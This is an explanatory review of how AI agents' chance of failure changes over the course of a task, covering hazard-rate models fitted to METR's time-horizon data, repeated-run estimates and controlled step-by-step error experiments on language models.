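If k equals β, an exponential distribution of difficulty makes the two sides equal. If k is greater than β, a Mittag-Leffler distribution does, which has a much longer tail. If k is less than β, no distribution does. The slope of the left side at u = 0 is minus the average difficulty, and the slope of the right side there is zero, so the average difficulty would have to be zero. Since difficulty can't be negative, every task would have zero difficulty and the agent would never fail.

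Mixing tasks of different difficulty can only make a success curve shallower, so the observed slope is a lower limit for k. The same holds for a Weibull curve, where k must be at least κ. The leading public model in October's METR data had a β of about 0.67, so its hazard could be falling (k = 0.7), constant (k = 1) or rising steeply (k = 3). With only one run per task, adding more tasks would never show which.

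A slope above 1 would rule out a constant or falling hazard in this model, but whether the slope is above 1 depends partly on which curve is fitted. A Weibull with κ = 0.8 and a log-logistic with β = 1.1 are about equally steep at 50% success, yet only the Weibull is compatible with a falling hazard. In Zhao's fits to METR's older data, β was above 1 for 15 of 32 models, whereas Hamilton's κ was below 1 for every model. These results differ mainly because the curves make different assumptions about very short tasks, where there is little evidence.

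Pranay Mahendrakar had made the general argument informally in an October 2026 preprint, *Three hazards under one horizon*. As Zhao describes it, Mahendrakar argues that three apparently competing accounts (a constant hazard, steps that get less reliable, and a log-logistic curve) describe the same data at different levels. According to the preprint's full title, the trend in 50% horizons barely depends on which account is right, but every forecast of high reliability does. Mahendrakar recommends that benchmarks run each task repeatedly and report how success rates vary from task to task, and also calls for realistic tasks in several versions of different lengths.

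### What a second run adds

Two runs of the same task share its difficulty. If nothing else connects them, the chance that both succeed is p², and squaring p doubles the exponent:

p² = exp(−2Z · (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z · (2^(1/k) · t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance of a single success on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over tasks gives Zhao's main result, that the two-run success rate at length t equals the single-run success rate at length 2^(1/k) · t. On a chart with doublings of human time on the horizontal axis, the two-run curve is the single-run curve moved left by 1/k doublings. The shift is one doubling if the hazard is constant, less than one if the hazard rises during the task, and more than one if it falls.

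In the two-type example, two runs both succeed on 0.4% of the hard four-hour tasks and 71% of the easy ones, for an average of 36%. If all four-hour tasks were alike, two runs would both succeed only 20% of the time (0.45 × 0.45), so the higher rate is evidence that tasks differ. The 36% also equals the single-run success rate at eight hours, as it should when k is 1, which is evidence that the hazard within each task is constant.

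The same average curve could also come from a different population of tasks, in which the hazard rises during every task. With k = 2, two runs of a four-hour task would both succeed 40% of the time, which is the single-run success rate at about 5.7 hours. An analyst therefore needs many tasks to tell a steadily rising hazard from a constant one, because the difference is only 40% versus 36%.

For any number of runs r, the probability that all r runs of the same task succeed, written pass^r, equals the single-run success rate on a task r^(1/k) times as long. The horizon at which four runs all succeed is therefore the single-run horizon divided by 4^(1/k).

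An analyst estimates a task's two-run rate by counting the share of pairs in which both runs succeeded. If an agent succeeds on four runs out of six, both runs succeed in 6 of the 15 possible pairs, or 40%. Squaring the success rate would give 44%, and this method overestimates on average because chance variation between runs inflates the square.

Zhao also showed that a rising hazard can be detected without assuming the Weibull form. Suppose that the hazard, averaged from the start of a task, never increases with length. Then a task twice as long carries at most as much accumulated risk as two runs of the original task. Two runs of a four-hour task therefore cannot both succeed more often than one run of an eight-hour task succeeds. If they do, the average hazard must rise over at least part of that range. This reasoning requires only that the difficulty multiplier has the same distribution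 at every length and that runs of a task are otherwise independent.

In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning that the agent passed every time or failed every time. They calculated that the figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and success depended only on the agent and the task's human time. The difference is strong evidence that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, but it is not enough to determine k. If the tasks varied enough in difficulty, more than 60% of the sets would be unanimous whether the agent's hazard was constant, rising or falling. Estimating k also requires comparing the agreement between runs with success on longer tasks.

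### METR's repeated runs

Zhao applied the method to METR's public run-by-run records for Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1. The two releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests. For each model, Zhao fitted a log-logistic curve to the single-run results and measured how far left the curve had to move to match the rate at which two runs of the same task both succeeded. The intervals come from resampling whole families of similar tasks.

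The analysis found no evidence of a hazard that falls during a task. Zhao repeated it with different weights and subsets of the tasks, producing more than 600 combinations of model and method, and the 95% interval for k never lay entirely below 1. This evidence is weaker than it would appear from the number of combinations, because they reuse the same runs and many of the intervals include 1. The data are compatible with a constant hazard for many models, and a falling hazard remains possible for some of them.

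The results for stronger models lean towards a rising hazard. The table shows how many models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes have an interval for k entirely above 1.

| Data used | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from separate batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
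| Only tasks with estimated human times | too few data | 0 of 6 |

The estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, k is 2.2 (interval 1.3 to 4.9) in the older release and 2.8 (interval 1.8 to 4.8) in the newer one. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, k is about 4 in the older release, but the interval runs from 1.7 to 26. If k were 26, nearly every task would be one the agent either always or never solves.

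Pairs from separate batches matter because runs that start together may succeed or fail together for reasons unrelated to the task. Only five of the ten leading models in the newer release had enough such pairs. The two whose intervals include 1 are Claude 4 Opus, with an estimate of 1.5 and a lower bound of 0.8, and Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimate of 1.8 and a lower bound of 0.95. The count in that row is therefore lower more because the intervals are wide than because the estimates are low.

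The results for measured human times are more troubling. Across all the models Zhao could analyse in the newer release, not just the leading ones, the median estimate of k is about 1.5 for all tasks, 1.3 for tasks with measured times and 1.0 for tasks with estimated times. The figure for all tasks is higher than the other two, though one would expect it to lie between them. The three medians cover somewhat different sets of models, which may be part of the reason.

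Another possible reason is that the mix of tasks changes with length. Most of the longest tasks have estimated times, so the kind of task changes along the success curve as well as the length. In Zhao's worked examples, a changing mix can turn a true k of 2 into an estimate of 1.4 or 3.1. Errors in the human times could also contribute, and Zhao could not identify the cause. Until the cause is known, the nine out of ten in the newer release is weak evidence for a rising hazard.

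The older release gives firmer results, but only for five models, all from 2025. For two of them, o3 and GPT-5, the fitted β was above 1, so the success curve alone pointed to a rising hazard in Zhao's model. Repeated runs change the conclusion only for the other three. Neither release includes the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026.

Running each task three times checks the method, because the three-run curve should shift log₂3, or about 1.6, times as much as the two-run curve. The method describes most of the models reasonably well, but the two shifts gave significantly different values of k for 5 of 20 models in the newer release and 3 of 31 in the older one. Only one of those eight cases was a leading model.

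*The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous paper under review for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027, independently reached a closely related conclusion. According to Zhao, it also used METR's repeated runs but estimated the distribution of task difficulty without assuming a formula for it. After correcting for differences between tasks, it found Weibull shapes above 1.

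The agreement supports the calculations, but it is not a replication because both analyses use METR's data. When Zhao tested the other method on artificial data with a known k, it tended to overestimate k, and its intervals missed the true value in two of four trials.

### What can bias the estimate

Correlation between runs is the most worrying problem because it makes a constant hazard look like a rising one. Runs that start together may share a server fault, or be nearly identical because the model chooses its words with little randomness. Both runs then succeed together more often than the task's difficulty would explain, which makes the shift smaller and the estimate of k larger. In one of Zhao's examples, a leftover correlation of 0.1 raises the estimate of k to 2.7 when the true value is 2.

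Zhao looked for this effect by comparing pairs from the same batch with pairs from separate batches, where batches are separated by at least an hour without new starts. The same-batch pairs showed no clear excess of agreement in either release. However, the test is weak and would detect an excess correlation of 0.1 only 5–13% of the time. Bringing a leading model's estimate down to k = 1 would require a correlation of at least 0.26 in the newer release and 0.57 in the older one. The test can rule out a correlation that large for the leading models in the newer release but not in the older one, so the separate-batch result matters more for the older release. Using separate batches does not remove causes of agreement that persist from one batch to the next.

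The choice of tasks can push the estimate the other way. The method needs at least two runs of each task, so it can go wrong if the number of runs depends on both a task's difficulty and its length. For example, if METR reran hard, long tasks more often, they would be over-represented. Zhao gives two examples with a constant hazard in which this kind of selection produces an estimated k of about 0.9 in one and 0.6 in the other. Removing tasks that every model solves or that none solves also lowered the estimated k to about 0.6 in an example with a constant hazard. Anyone reanalysing a benchmark should therefore keep those tasks, even though they seem useless for comparing models.

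Random errors in human times usually make k look too small. They spread the recorded times more widely than the true ones, so the same shift covers more doublings on the recorded scale. Zhao used the error sizes from Barry's note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), to estimate that removing this error would raise the leading models' median k from 1.9 to 2.3 in the newer release and from 2.6 to 2.9 in the older one. The correction assumes that recorded times scatter around the true ones. But when an expert gives ten different tasks the same round figure, the true times scatter around the recorded one. Errors like that do not bias k, so correcting for them would make k too large.

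Errors that affect every task equally don't change k, because they shift the single-run and two-run curves by the same amount. They do change the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error that grows with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR's stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, but could not test this without more data from METR. If they did, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. This would compress the recorded scale, make the two-run shift look too small, and make the estimate of k too high.

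### The prefix assumption

Even a perfect estimate of k from these data would describe risk during a task only if the prefix assumption holds, meaning that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be on their own. Let P(s | c) be the chance that a run is still correct after s steps of a c-step task. For a two-hour task and the one-hour task that forms its first half, the assumption is that P(1 hour | 2 hours) = P(1 hour | 1 hour).

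Pass-or-fail results contain only P(c | c), the chance of getting through the whole task. Suppose all tasks of the same length are equally hard, and an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 49% of two-hour tasks. One explanation is that the second hour is riskier than the first. The agent gets through the first hour of either task 80% of the time and then the second hour 61% of the time, which gives 49%. Another is that two-hour tasks are harder from the first minute, perhaps because they involve more files. The agent gets through each hour of a two-hour task 70% of the time, which also gives 49%, with a constant hazard throughout the run.

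Repeated runs do not help here, because under either explanation two runs both succeed on 64% of one-hour tasks and 24% of two-hour tasks. An analyst would report k = 1.7 in both cases, although the second agent's true within-task shape is 1 and the other 0.7 comes from longer tasks being harder. The explanations can be separated only by recording how many two-hour runs are still on course after one hour, which would be 80% if failures come late and 70% if longer tasks are harder.

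Zhao proved that this problem does not depend on the choice of statistical method. If each task's success rate would fall as the task got longer, an analyst can treat the rate at each length as the chance of surviving to that point. The resulting account always satisfies the prefix assumption and fits the results exactly, whatever happened in the early steps. Any statistic calculated from pass-or-fail results will then be the same under the invented account and the true one.

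There are exceptions. If an agent did better on the longer versions of tasks than on the shorter ones, the prefix assumption would be false, because completing a whole task includes completing its first part. Repeated runs can also expose less obvious violations of the assumption. Suppose an agent always solves half of the 24-step tasks and never solves the other half, but solves every 48-step task on half of its attempts. Its average is 50% at both lengths, so single runs would not show the violation. Two runs on the same task both succeed 50% of the time at 24 steps and 25% at 48. Under the prefix assumption, the tasks that the agent never solves at 24 steps would also be impossible at 48, but the agent solves them on half of its attempts.

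Longer tasks often come with more code, longer instructions or more files, any of which could make their opening steps harder. This would steepen the success curve just as a rising hazard would, which makes this most likely source of error harder to detect. The anonymous ICLR submission gives the formula for a simple case. If difficulty is proportional to task length raised to some power, the shape estimated from different tasks is the within-task k plus that power. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate of 2.2 in the older release could therefore reflect a constant hazard (k = 1) and difficulty that grows as length to the power 1.2. It could even reflect a falling hazard (k = 0.8) if the power were 1.4.

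Long tasks may also begin with easier work, such as routine set-up, in which case the estimate would be too low. METR's pass-or-fail records cannot show which is more common. In controlled experiments on a simple arithmetic task, Zhao found that two models made more mistakes on the same opening steps when the task was longer. It is unknown whether this also happens on METR's software tasks. To find out, an evaluator would need tasks of different lengths that begin with the same work, and a record of whether each run was still correct at the end of that shared part.

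## Testing whether errors compound from step to step

Experimenters design tasks in which a program can check the agent's answer after every step, so they can see exactly when a run goes wrong. They can also lengthen these tasks without changing the opening steps. The tasks are artificial, but they allow direct tests of the common claim that an agent's errors compound.

The claim that errors compound may simply mean that a small, constant chance of error at each step adds up over many steps. It can also mean that the chance rises as the task goes on, because earlier mistakes or the amount of earlier work makes the next step harder.

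### The argument and the replies to it

If an agent gets each step right with probability r, and every step has to be right, it completes n steps with probability r^n. (Here r is a success rate, whereas in pass^r it is the number of runs.) With r = 0.99, the agent completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks. People often credit this argument to Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, whose slides for a March 2023 debate included one titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". In LeCun's version, the steps were tokens, which an autoregressive model writes one at a time.

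*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two assumptions behind the formula: the chance of getting a step right (r) is constant and independent of other steps, and the model never corrects a mistake. The paper also points out that the formula can support optimism. The 50% horizon, counted in steps, is about 0.69/(1 − r), so raising r from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens it tenfold, from 69 steps to 693. That gain of less than one percentage point would barely be visible on a test made of short questions. Ord's half-life is the same calculation with human minutes in place of steps.

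Critics of the argument can reject either assumption. Errors are not independent if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half, for an average of 99%. It completes 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if it were 99% accurate on every task, because most of the errors occur in runs that would have failed anyway.

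The error rate could also change during a task. If it rises steadily from zero to 2% at step 100, it averages 1% over those steps, and the agent completes 37% of 100-step tasks, the same as with a constant 1% rate. But it completes 78% of 50-step tasks, compared with 61% at the constant rate, and if the error rate keeps rising at the same pace, 2% of 200-step tasks, compared with 13%. A success rate at a single length therefore cannot show whether the error rate is rising.

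The other reply is that agents correct themselves. The table shows success rates for an agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but immediately repairs some of those mistakes.

| Mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing 90% of mistakes has the same effect as making a tenth as many. Success still declines, but later, and by 1,000 steps it has again fallen to 37%.

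The decline stops if mistakes stay repairable. Suppose the agent goes off course on 1% of steps, but has a 10% chance of getting back on course at each step after that. After a few dozen steps, about 91% of runs (0.10 / 0.11) are on course at any moment, and that share is the same at step 10,000. How well the r^n argument holds therefore depends on whether agents notice their mistakes and can still undo the damage. A mistake that crashes a program is easy to notice, but a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may be a silent error, which doesn't stop the run and is found only if someone checks.

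### Following a plan supplied in advance

Sinha and colleagues tested how often models go wrong when they don't have to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired each of 100 common five-letter words with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, they gave the model a word, and it had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

Models that answered without writing out any reasoning did badly, although five of the seven got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. The errors came from having to look up numbers and keep a running total at the same time, since the models made almost none when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of them.

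Accuracy per turn also fell during the run. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even when all the earlier totals were correct, smaller models were less accurate than on the first turn, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

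The largest models tested this way, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy also fell as errors were added to the history, so making models bigger had largely solved the problem of length but not self-conditioning.

Only the harm from length raises the hazard, because the hazard concerns runs that haven't failed yet, and those have a correct history. Self-conditioning starts after the first mistake. It can't change the result if that mistake has already ruined the task, but it makes recovery less likely when the agent could still recover. It therefore weakens the reply about self-correction, but it isn't evidence that a first mistake becomes more likely as a run goes on.

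Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3's "thinking" versions on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have steered these models toward correct answers instead of likely continuations of the text. Another possible reason is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. Asking models to check their earlier totals helped much less. It improved some models' accuracy on early turns, but the checks filled up the context and introduced new arithmetic mistakes.

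Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models failed beyond about six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176, all at 80% accuracy. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error every 10,000 steps.

### When falling accuracy is not a rising hazard

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine models, including Llama-3.2-1B, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. All nine are old or small by the standards of late 2026. In three of the four kinds of task, the model receives a series of instructions, such as account transactions or edits to a string of letters. In the fourth, which is closer to an agent's work, the model has to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool that reveals one link at a time.

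Seven of the nine models always reached the end of a two-link chain. With 16 links, the best success rate was 33% and four models never succeeded. The reported rates are all close to multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 15 runs, so small differences between them mean little.

Mittal concludes that success falls as r^n, because that curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But on the hidden chain, success fell faster than r^n for some of the stronger models. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of eight-link chains. At a constant error rate, it would have completed about 75% of 16-link chains, but it completed 13%.

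Mittal also infers that the hazard rose during runs from the fall in average accuracy per step, from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But average accuracy would fall even if the hazard were constant, because, according to Mittal, models rarely recovered from a mistake, so a typical failed run has correct steps early and wrong steps late. The relevant figure would be accuracy in the last third among runs with no earlier mistake.

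The paper's projections for well-known benchmarks have a similar problem. Mittal derives success rates of 42% at eight steps and 24% at 100 steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. No single per-step reliability gives both projections. An average over very reliable and very unreliable models could produce both, but it would not describe any one agent.

Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the context. When Mittal kept only recent history and a summary of the current state, success fell faster as tasks got longer. Sinha and colleagues found the reverse for Gemma3 12B, which kept a correct total for longer when it saw only the latest turns. The effect of shortening the history probably depends on what is removed. For Gemma, the latest total contained everything needed for the next addition, so the cuts probably removed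 mostly old mistakes, whereas Mittal's cuts probably also removed reasoning that the model still needed.

### Sharper drops than a constant error rate allows

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested r^n more directly in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models repetitive problems to solve without tools. The models had to replace every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, add long numbers, or multiply strings of Pauli operators (symbols from quantum mechanics with a small multiplication table).

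A constant error rate fitted none of the 19 combinations of model and task. Success stayed near 100% up to a certain length, then fell sharply. It crossed 50% at lengths ranging from 7 to 344 symbols. Four curves fitted this drop about equally well. The best on 14 of the 19 was a stretched exponential, also called a Weibull curve, with a shape above 1. Hamilton's fits to METR's tasks gave shapes below 1. This contrast would be expected if a mixture of easy and hard tasks flattens METR's curve, since random strings of the same length should differ much less in difficulty.

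Splitting the task provides another test, because if n steps succeed with probability r^n, splitting them shouldn't help. Two halves both succeed with probability r^(n/2) × r^(n/2) = r^n. When Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on the Pauli strings in two separate halves, the length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 symbols to 136, and with three parts it rose to 155. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit when it combined the answers. Even when it had multiplied every part correctly, it got the final answer wrong 18% of the time with two parts and 24% with three.

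Hou and colleagues put ten problems in each prompt, so adding ten symbols to each string added about 100 symbols to the reply. Part of the sharp drop may therefore come from the length of the whole reply rather than the length of each string.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose a mechanism for such cliffs. A language model uses attention, a set of weights on earlier tokens, to determine how much each one affects the next token. The researchers suppose that these weights are slightly wrong, that the errors accumulate over the text, and that the model writes a wrong token only when the accumulated error crosses a threshold. The model would therefore almost never fail on short tasks.

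In the mathematical version, the largest error during a task of length c has q independent random components, each with a typical size proportional to c. The chance of a fully correct answer is then

P(correct) = P(χ²_q < q / (νc²))

where χ²_q is the sum of q squared standard normal variables and ν is a noise rate. The number q roughly counts the wrong tokens that could plausibly appear.

The fitted values for DeepSeek R1 are ν = 0.0005 and q = 2.8 on a task of repeatedly multiplying a number and adding to it. The table compares the success rates these values imply with those implied by a constant error rate, chosen to give the same success rate at 50 steps.

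| Steps | Accumulating error | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 97% | 72% |
| 50 | 51% | 51% |
| 100 | 12% | 26% |
| 200 | 2% | 7% |
| 800 | 0.04% | 0.002% |

For very long tasks, the formula's value falls in proportion to 1/c^q, which is slower than any exponential decay. If the formula were treated as a survival curve, its hazard would rise up to the cliff and fall for tasks well past it, like the hazard of a log-logistic curve with β above 1.

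Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using DeepSeek R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. The formula fitted the results well in nearly every case, while the assumption of a constant chance of error per token fitted them poorly. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. They suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt specified one digit-by-digit method, the formula fitted.

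A version in which the errors partly cancel, so that they grow with the square root of length, fitted equally well on average, so a good fit doesn't establish the mechanism. An intervention gives better support. If models go wrong by attending to irrelevant digits, labelling the digits should help. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each digit with its place value raised its multiplication accuracy above that of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

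### The same steps inside a longer task

A sharp drop in success as tasks get longer could mean either that late steps are riskier or that every step of a long task is harder. The prefix assumption rules out the second possibility, and Zhao designed an experiment to test that assumption.

Each problem starts with a number and two lists of coefficients. At every step, the model multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. The 24-step version of a problem is exactly the first half of the 48-step version. Zhao generated 100 problems and had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, attempt each one eight times at each length.

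The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when they were the first half of a longer task. The share of correct runs was higher in the short version for 65 problems, equal for 18 and lower for 17. Zhao ran four preregistered experiments with new problems each time, and the gap appeared in all of them. It ranged from 9.5 to 15.5 percentage points across the three on Qwen3-8B.

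A longer task has longer lists in the prompt and requires the model to produce more values. To measure how much each difference contributed to the gap, Zhao's third experiment gave the model lists of 48 entries and told it to output only the first 24 values. Since the instruction might itself have an effect, another version added it to lists of 24 entries. The fourth experiment repeated this on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with tasks of 48 and 96 steps because 48 steps had proved too easy. The table shows how many percentage points each change took off the success rate on the shared steps.

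| Change | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists in the prompt | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Asking for twice as many values | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Adding the instruction | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

Longer lists harmed both models most, though they added only 144 tokens to the prompt for Qwen3-8B. Asking for more values had no clear effect on Qwen3-8B (95% interval: −3.5 to 5.8 points). The second row also includes the effect of dropping the instruction, so it doesn't isolate the effect of requested length.

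Some of gpt-oss-20b's larger gap comes from runs that gave no usable answer. Zhao counted these as failures, and they made up 69 of the 800 long runs. Even if all 69 had got the shared steps right, the total gap would still be at least 22.8 points.

For Qwen3-8B at its recommended settings, most of the harm occurred near the end of the shared steps. On steps 19 to 24, the failure rate among runs that were still correct was 1.8% if the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% if it continued to step 48. Many of the wrong values could have come from reading a neighbouring entry in the list. But entries further away often matched the wrong values by chance, so the data do not show whether the model lost its place or went wrong during a longer stretch of reasoning.

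The hazard also rose within runs. If it were constant on each problem, a single run would get all 48 steps right as often as two runs of the same problem both got the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the single-run rate was 50 percentage points lower than the two-run rate. In the fourth, with the lengths doubled, it was 13 points lower. This comparison uses only runs of the longer task, so it doesn't depend on the prefix assumption. It shows that risk built up faster in the second half on some problems, though not necessarily on most.

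Longer tasks were therefore harder on the steps they shared with shorter ones, and their later steps were even harder. Pass-or-fail results combine the two effects. In the second experiment, Zhao applied the repeated-run method to final results at different lengths and estimated a k of 5.2. The same method gave 3.6 when applied to steps within the same runs. Estimates of k from METR's data could be too high for the same reason, but this experiment can't show by how much.

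### What gets harder

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored the parts of each step separately. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed 400 records one after another. It had to number each record, add two figures and flag any record whose code had appeared before. Over 20 runs, it never misnumbered a record. The rate of mistakes in processing the current record, including the addition, stayed near 0.4% per step. The hazard of a mistake in flagging duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

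That rise occurred because the model had more to remember in later steps, not because it got worse at the same job. When the original code had appeared 5 or 40 records earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The extra mistakes involved codes from 150 or 300 records earlier, which could only come up late, and new codes that the model wrongly flagged as repeats. Edits to a large program may likewise get harder for an agent as the number of files it has changed grows, even if its skill at any one edit is constant.

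The model counted reliably only when its earlier answers were left unchanged. When Serval added 10 to the count in one of them, all 20 runs carried the wrong count forward. With a reminder of the true count before each new record, all 20 returned to it within two steps.

Inserting irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in every run but had no clear effect on the addition. Serval intended a list of the codes already seen to help. The list reduced the mistakes with duplicates but also made the count go wrong in every run, a trade-off that an overall error rate would not have shown.

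In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) chose questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three on their own, then put several unrelated ones in the same prompt. Accuracy fell on most kinds of question, which is another reason why longer work can be harder. Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, lost about seven percentage points on hard science questions when it received ten at once.

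The models were spending less reasoning on each question. Tokens per question typically scaled as the number of questions to the power −0.54, so with ten questions each got about 29% of the reasoning it would have had alone. The cut was about the same for every question. The models could still answer easy questions with less reasoning, but they often failed those that needed long reasoning. Nobody had told them to save tokens, and nearly all the answers fitted easily within the context limit.

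This cannot explain all of Zhao's result, because Qwen3-8B used more tokens per step on the longer chains (195, up from 144). When Zhao replaced the chain with independent sums, tokens per step fell slightly, as Li and colleagues would predict, and accuracy on the shared sums fell by 3.6 points. So lengthening a task can reduce accuracy even if no step uses the result of an earlier one.

### How to run such a test

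It is most useful to record whether each run is still correct after every step, or at least at one point chosen in advance. An evaluator can then calculate the hazard, which is the chance of a mistake at a given step among runs with no earlier mistake. Accuracy over all runs and the average position of the first mistake measure different things. As Serval points out, the share of runs without a mistake declines whether the error rate is constant or rising.

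If steps involve several kinds of work, each kind needs its own score. Serval's first scoring program gave each line only one label, so when the count was wrong, it didn't record whether the addition was wrong too. That alone could have produced the finding that irrelevant text harmed the count much more than the addition, so Serval had to rescore everything.

A test of the prefix assumption should run the short and long tasks under the same conditions. Zhao submitted all the runs in one shuffled batch, so that a slow or faulty server would affect both lengths. For each problem, the evaluator takes the share of short runs that were correct at the chosen point and subtracts the same share for long runs. If length makes no difference, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive. The evaluator can therefore flip the signs at random thousands of times and count how often the average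 is as large as the real one. This test requires the runs to be independent.

An experiment can also give each problem in only one length. Zhao simulated this by assigning half of the problems to each length, and still detected the effect in all 200 random splits of the second experiment and in 76% of splits of the third.

Finding the cause requires testing versions of the task that each change one thing. Sinha and colleagues corrected the model's earlier answers and then added errors to them, which separates the effect of past mistakes from the effect of length. Lengthening the input without asking for more output isolates the effect of having more to read.

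### From number lists to leading agents

None of these experiments tested a current leading agent with its usual tools. Raju and Netrapalli acknowledge that language models can easily write programs to solve the test problems, so an agent with a command line doesn't have to do long arithmetic unaided. Agents can also run tests and reread files, and they often have several acceptable ways to finish a job. Most of the experiments count a run as failed after one wrong value, so they don't measure recovery from errors, which could invalidate the r^n argument.

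The numbers also vary greatly between models, with 120 additions for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2,176 for GPT-5. A sharp drop at 50 steps in an older model is therefore a poor guide to where a current one would fail. Self-conditioning may matter less now that leading models reason before they answer, but Sinha and colleagues showed this only for Qwen3 models keeping a running total. A mistake in a large software project could be much harder to recover from, because later work builds on it.

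The evidence that longer tasks make individual steps harder is more likely to generalize. It comes from several kinds of task, and Li and colleagues found the effect in a leading 2026 model. Zhao's larger model showed a bigger effect than the smaller one, though on tasks twice as long. As real projects grow, agents also have more to read and remember. A constant hazard is therefore a doubtful default assumption for long agent runs, but this evidence doesn't establish that the hazard rises, since tests and other feedback could offset the added difficulty.

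Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They judged that agents had repeated or built on their own earlier mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. The share was 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. These are rough estimates, because whether a step was wrong is often a matter of opinion in such tasks.

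## Finding the failure point in real agent runs

In ordinary agent work, no program checks each step against a known answer. A coding agent can read files in any order, switch approaches, or break something and repair it later. To determine when such a run failed, an analyst has to decide what counts as failure and then find where it happened in a log that may be hundreds of steps long.

### Four moments in a failed run

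*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhao paper on within-task hazards) marks three moments in each of 1,184 failed runs on terminal-based coding tasks. The decisive error is the mistake that determines the failure. Lock-in is the point after which the agent never gets back on course. The first visible sign is the first output, such as an error message, that shows something is wrong. The end of the run is a fourth moment, and the only one a program can record without anyone judging the log. An agent's first mistake may be none of these, since agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs.

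In one of the failed runs, GPT-5 had to find a project's repository (the folder whose history the program Git tracks) and build a website inside it. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without an error message, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder. It wrote every page of the site there, and nothing looked wrong until step 23, when it tried to save the work and Git failed with the error that the folder was not a repository. The run ended at step 23 or later, so dating the failure by the end of the run would place it more than ten times as late as the decisive error at step 2.

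In half of the failed runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. Half of the failed runs had locked in by about step 12, and among runs with a visible sign, half had shown it by about step 16. The median run lasted 27 steps. Within a run, the median gap between error and lock-in was only one step, so agents typically had less time to recover than the difference between steps 7 and 12. There was no gap in 39% of runs, while in 20% the agent could still have recovered more than ten steps after the error.

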